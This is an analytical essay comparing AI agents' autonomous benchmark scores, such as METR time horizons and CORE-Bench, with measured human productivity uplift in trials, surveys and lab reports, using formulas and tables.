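The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) re-estimated them in January with more tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. A METR post that month on the method's limitations put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Its author did not know whether the true horizon of a recent Claude model, apparently Opus 4.5, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so the table shows both.

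| Measure | Early 2025 | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of a leading Claude model | 1 hour | 3.5 to 6.5 hours | 3.5 to 6.5 times |
| Naive prediction for two-hour tasks | 1.55 | 2.6 to 3.8 | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| Uplift in METR's trials, returning developers | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.45 times |
| Self-reported gain in value | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 times |

Making the horizon 6.5 times as long multiplies the naive prediction of uplift by only 2.4, because the model could already do some of the two-hour tasks. Expecting uplift to grow in proportion to the horizon would therefore be far too optimistic, even if assistance had no overheads.

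The naive prediction also grew faster than measured uplift, but this is weak evidence of a trend bias. If we treat the two trials as independent, the measured growth of 1.45 could be from about 1.05 to 2.0, which overlaps with the predicted range. The 0.84 also comes from all 16 original developers, only ten of whom returned. The selection problem would also make the measured growth too low.

The evidence for a level bias is stronger. A naive prediction of at least 2.6 is well above 1.6, the top of the interval for the returning developers. Including the missing tasks could raise that limit, but they would have to be a large share of the work, or AI would have to save an enormous amount of time on them.

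The survey and the trials show similar growth. That could be a coincidence, since the survey measured value and asked people to remember how useful AI had been a year earlier. If it isn't, repeated surveys could be a reasonable guide to the trend in uplift, even though they overstate its level.

### The CORE-Bench trial

A benchmark that agents have nearly solved is a harder test of the naive prediction, because small changes in p near 100% change the prediction hugely. When the original CORE-Bench came out, the best agent passed 22% of its hardest tasks. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* expected higher scores to mean agents "that are actually useful to scientists". According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard page, the benchmark's creators later declared it solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in the Claude Code harness than in their own.

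Nadgir and colleagues then corrected errors in the tasks and removed ones that agents could answer by looking up a stored result. GPT-5.4 still passed 97.4% of the remaining tasks in the Codex harness at its highest reasoning setting. With the same setup, it also passed all 19 tasks in a separate set, most of them from engineering and physics, which the main benchmark didn't cover.

They used this agent and setting in their trial with people. Ten of the 20 papers were award-winning machine learning papers and ten were from the social sciences. Each had a single target, such as the 79.20% accuracy that a paper on graph neural networks reports for one dataset. Five evaluators, all with master's degrees in data science, attempted ten papers each, five with the agent and five without. Every paper was attempted at least once with the agent and at least once without it, and no evaluator worked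 on a paper they had seen while helping to choose the papers. Without the agent, evaluators could search the web but had to avoid AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. All 50 attempts had a three-hour limit.

Some papers take longer to reproduce than others, and some people work faster, so Nadgir and colleagues estimated the effect with

log(duration) = paper effect + person effect + β × manual + error

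where "manual" is 1 for an attempt without the agent and 0 for an attempt with it. They found β = 0.7485. Manual sessions therefore lasted e^0.7485, or 2.11, times as long. With only five people, the uncertainty is considerable. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.8.

| Outcome | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the published result | 18 | 15 |
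| Didn't match, or found no usable result | 7 | 5 |
| Reached the three-hour limit | 0 | 5 |

The agent mainly helped people work faster. Among attempts that ended before the limit, people matched the published result about as often with the agent (18 of 25) as without it (15 of 20).

The agent needed no help in 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, but help was still useful in the other six. In one, the agent worked out that training all 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days and stopped to ask, and the evaluator agreed to use models that the paper's authors had already trained. In another, the agent ran the code on the wrong sample of a dataset until the evaluator told it to check the paper. In a third, the agent wasted more than half an hour because it hadn't followed the instructions about which version of the R programming language to install.

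### From a 39-fold prediction to a twofold gain

Most of the gap between the naive prediction of 39 and the measured 2.11 seems to arise because the benchmark's tasks differ from the trial's papers.

Every CORE-Bench task comes from a paper whose code somebody has already reproduced. The trial's papers had no such guarantee, and Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two social science papers that earlier replicators had not been able to reproduce perfectly. If we use the 18 matches in 25 assisted attempts as the pass rate, p is 72%, and the naive prediction falls from 39-fold to 3.6-fold on these less tidy tasks. The 72% isn't a true autonomous score, since people helped in some of those attempts. It also counts as a failure any case where the published code can't produce the published number, even though an agent that correctly reports this has done useful work.

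The three-hour limit explains much less. If the five unfinished manual attempts had needed six hours each, the estimate would rise to roughly 2.4. Even at 30 hours each, it would be only about 3.3, because they are just five of 25 attempts and the model uses logarithms.

The way sessions were timed explains some of the rest, because the measured time included the time the paper's code took to run. Nadgir and colleagues chose papers whose code should need less than 45 minutes of computing. If the code runs for 30 minutes of a two-hour manual session, no assistant can make the session more than four times as fast without finding a faster way to run the code.

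The evaluators were also co-authors, and they may have worked a little harder in the assisted sessions if they wanted the agent to do well. The true uplift would then be lower than 2.11 and the level bias even larger. Nadgir and colleagues recorded and published the session logs partly to guard against this.

The gain of 2.11 is also much better than the slowdown in METR's first trial, but we can't credit all of the difference to better models. METR's developers knew their code extremely well and had to satisfy strict reviewers, while the CORE-Bench evaluators were seeing the code for the first time and had only one number to find. The evaluators most often found the agent useful for installing old software and working out which script to run, and an agent can save a lot of time on those tasks.

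CORE-Bench is also the clearest case of a trend bias. As the score rose from 22% to 97.4%, the naive prediction of uplift grew about 30-fold from 1.28. Nobody measured the earlier agent's uplift, but if that agent saved no time, uplift has roughly doubled. For uplift to have grown 30-fold, the earlier agent would have had to make people about 14 times slower, which they could have avoided by not using it. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the benchmark, but corrections to some of the tasks can't account for a difference that large.

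### Inside the laboratories

By Anthropic's own assessment, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. In September, the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These figures are consistent. If Claude saved people all the time they would have spent on the 26% of the work it leads, they would work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace. So the lack of a twofold acceleration isn't evidence that the 26% overstates Claude's usefulness.

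The 26% figure could overstate or understate the time saved. People still have to supervise work that an AI leads, so handing over 26% of the work saves them less than 26% of their time. But Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead. If that help made the remaining 74% go 1.3 times as fast, the work as a whole would go 1.76 times as fast, again ignoring supervision. A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, so its researchers could work twice as fast without its models improving twice as fast.

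Outside researchers can see a small part of this work. Epoch AI examined changes that 41 core contributors made to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate for each change and added these up into a daily total for each contributor.

| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Days with at least 24 hours |
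|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

An engineer can't do 24 hours of unaided work in a normal working day, so something must have multiplied her output on those days. The shares fell in mid-2025 and rose only in 2026. The first row covers just 101 working days, so its 2% is two days.

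The estimates are too rough to give an average uplift. On a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate for the last quarter were half the true value, the share of 24-hour days would be 25%, not 8%. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The study also doesn't establish that AI caused the increase.

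The change is uneven compared with the growth in autonomous scores over the same year. By these estimates, on about 75% of days in the latest quarter, a contributor still produced work that would have taken less than 12 hours without AI. AI may have given little help on those days, or the engineers may have spent them on reviews, plans and experiments that don't appear as changes in the repository.

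### Whether the bias changes sign

As agents improve, they fail less often, so there are fewer failed drafts for people to repair. This reduces the main reason why autonomous scores understate uplift. If a failed draft saves a share s of the work, and instructing, waiting and checking take a share c of the unaided time, then

uplift = 1/((1 − p)(1 − s) + c)

The naive prediction is too low when s(1 − p) > c and too high when s(1 − p) < c. The table uses s = 0.5 and c = 0.2.

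| Pass rate p | Naive prediction | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

In this example, the score understates uplift until the pass rate reaches 60% and overstates it after that. If the overheads also fell, the score could understate uplift again. At a pass rate of 90%, this would happen if c dropped below 0.05.

The experiments fit this pattern only loosely. The naive prediction was too low on CentaurEval's programming tasks, which AI alone almost always failed, and far too high at CORE-Bench's autonomous score of 97.4%. But it was already too high at a score of 38% in METR's first trial, probably because failed drafts saved those developers little time or even wasted some of it. The three studies also used different people, tasks and models. A proper test would repeat the same tasks with successive models and new participants each time.

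The answer also depends on whether we count the length of the whole session or only the time the evaluator spends on it. In the CORE-Bench trial, an agent that needed no help could have left the evaluator free to do something else for most of the session, but Nadgir and colleagues didn't measure how much of each session needed her attention. If a manual session keeps her busy throughout, the uplift in her own time is 2.11 divided by the share of the assisted session that needs her attention.

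| Share of the assisted session that needs her | Uplift in her own time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 21 |
| 5% | 42 |

The naive prediction of 39 is too low if she is needed for less than about 5.4% of the session, or three minutes of every hour. She might need that long just to start the machine, paste in the prompt and read the result.

Sessions that go wrong make it hard to get the average that low. Suppose every assisted session lasts an hour, and each of the 19 that went smoothly took five minutes of a person's attention, while each of the other six took 30. The average is then 11 minutes, for an uplift of about 11.5 in her own time. The six difficult sessions account for almost two thirds of the attention. An agent that needed help half as often would save much more of her time than one that finished the easy sessions in half the time, although the faster agent would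 do more to reduce the total duration, which is what the trial measured.

METR's second trial had a similar problem, because its developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy and then couldn't say how much time the first task had taken. As agents need less help, a trial that records only start and end times will increasingly measure how fast the agent works.

Checking would probably limit the gain more in original research than it did here. The evaluators could usually tell at once whether the agent had succeeded by comparing its result with a published number, which a researcher trying a new method would not have. If she needed another 30 minutes to check each result, her average time would rise from 11 minutes to 41, and the uplift in her own time would fall from 11.5 to about 3.
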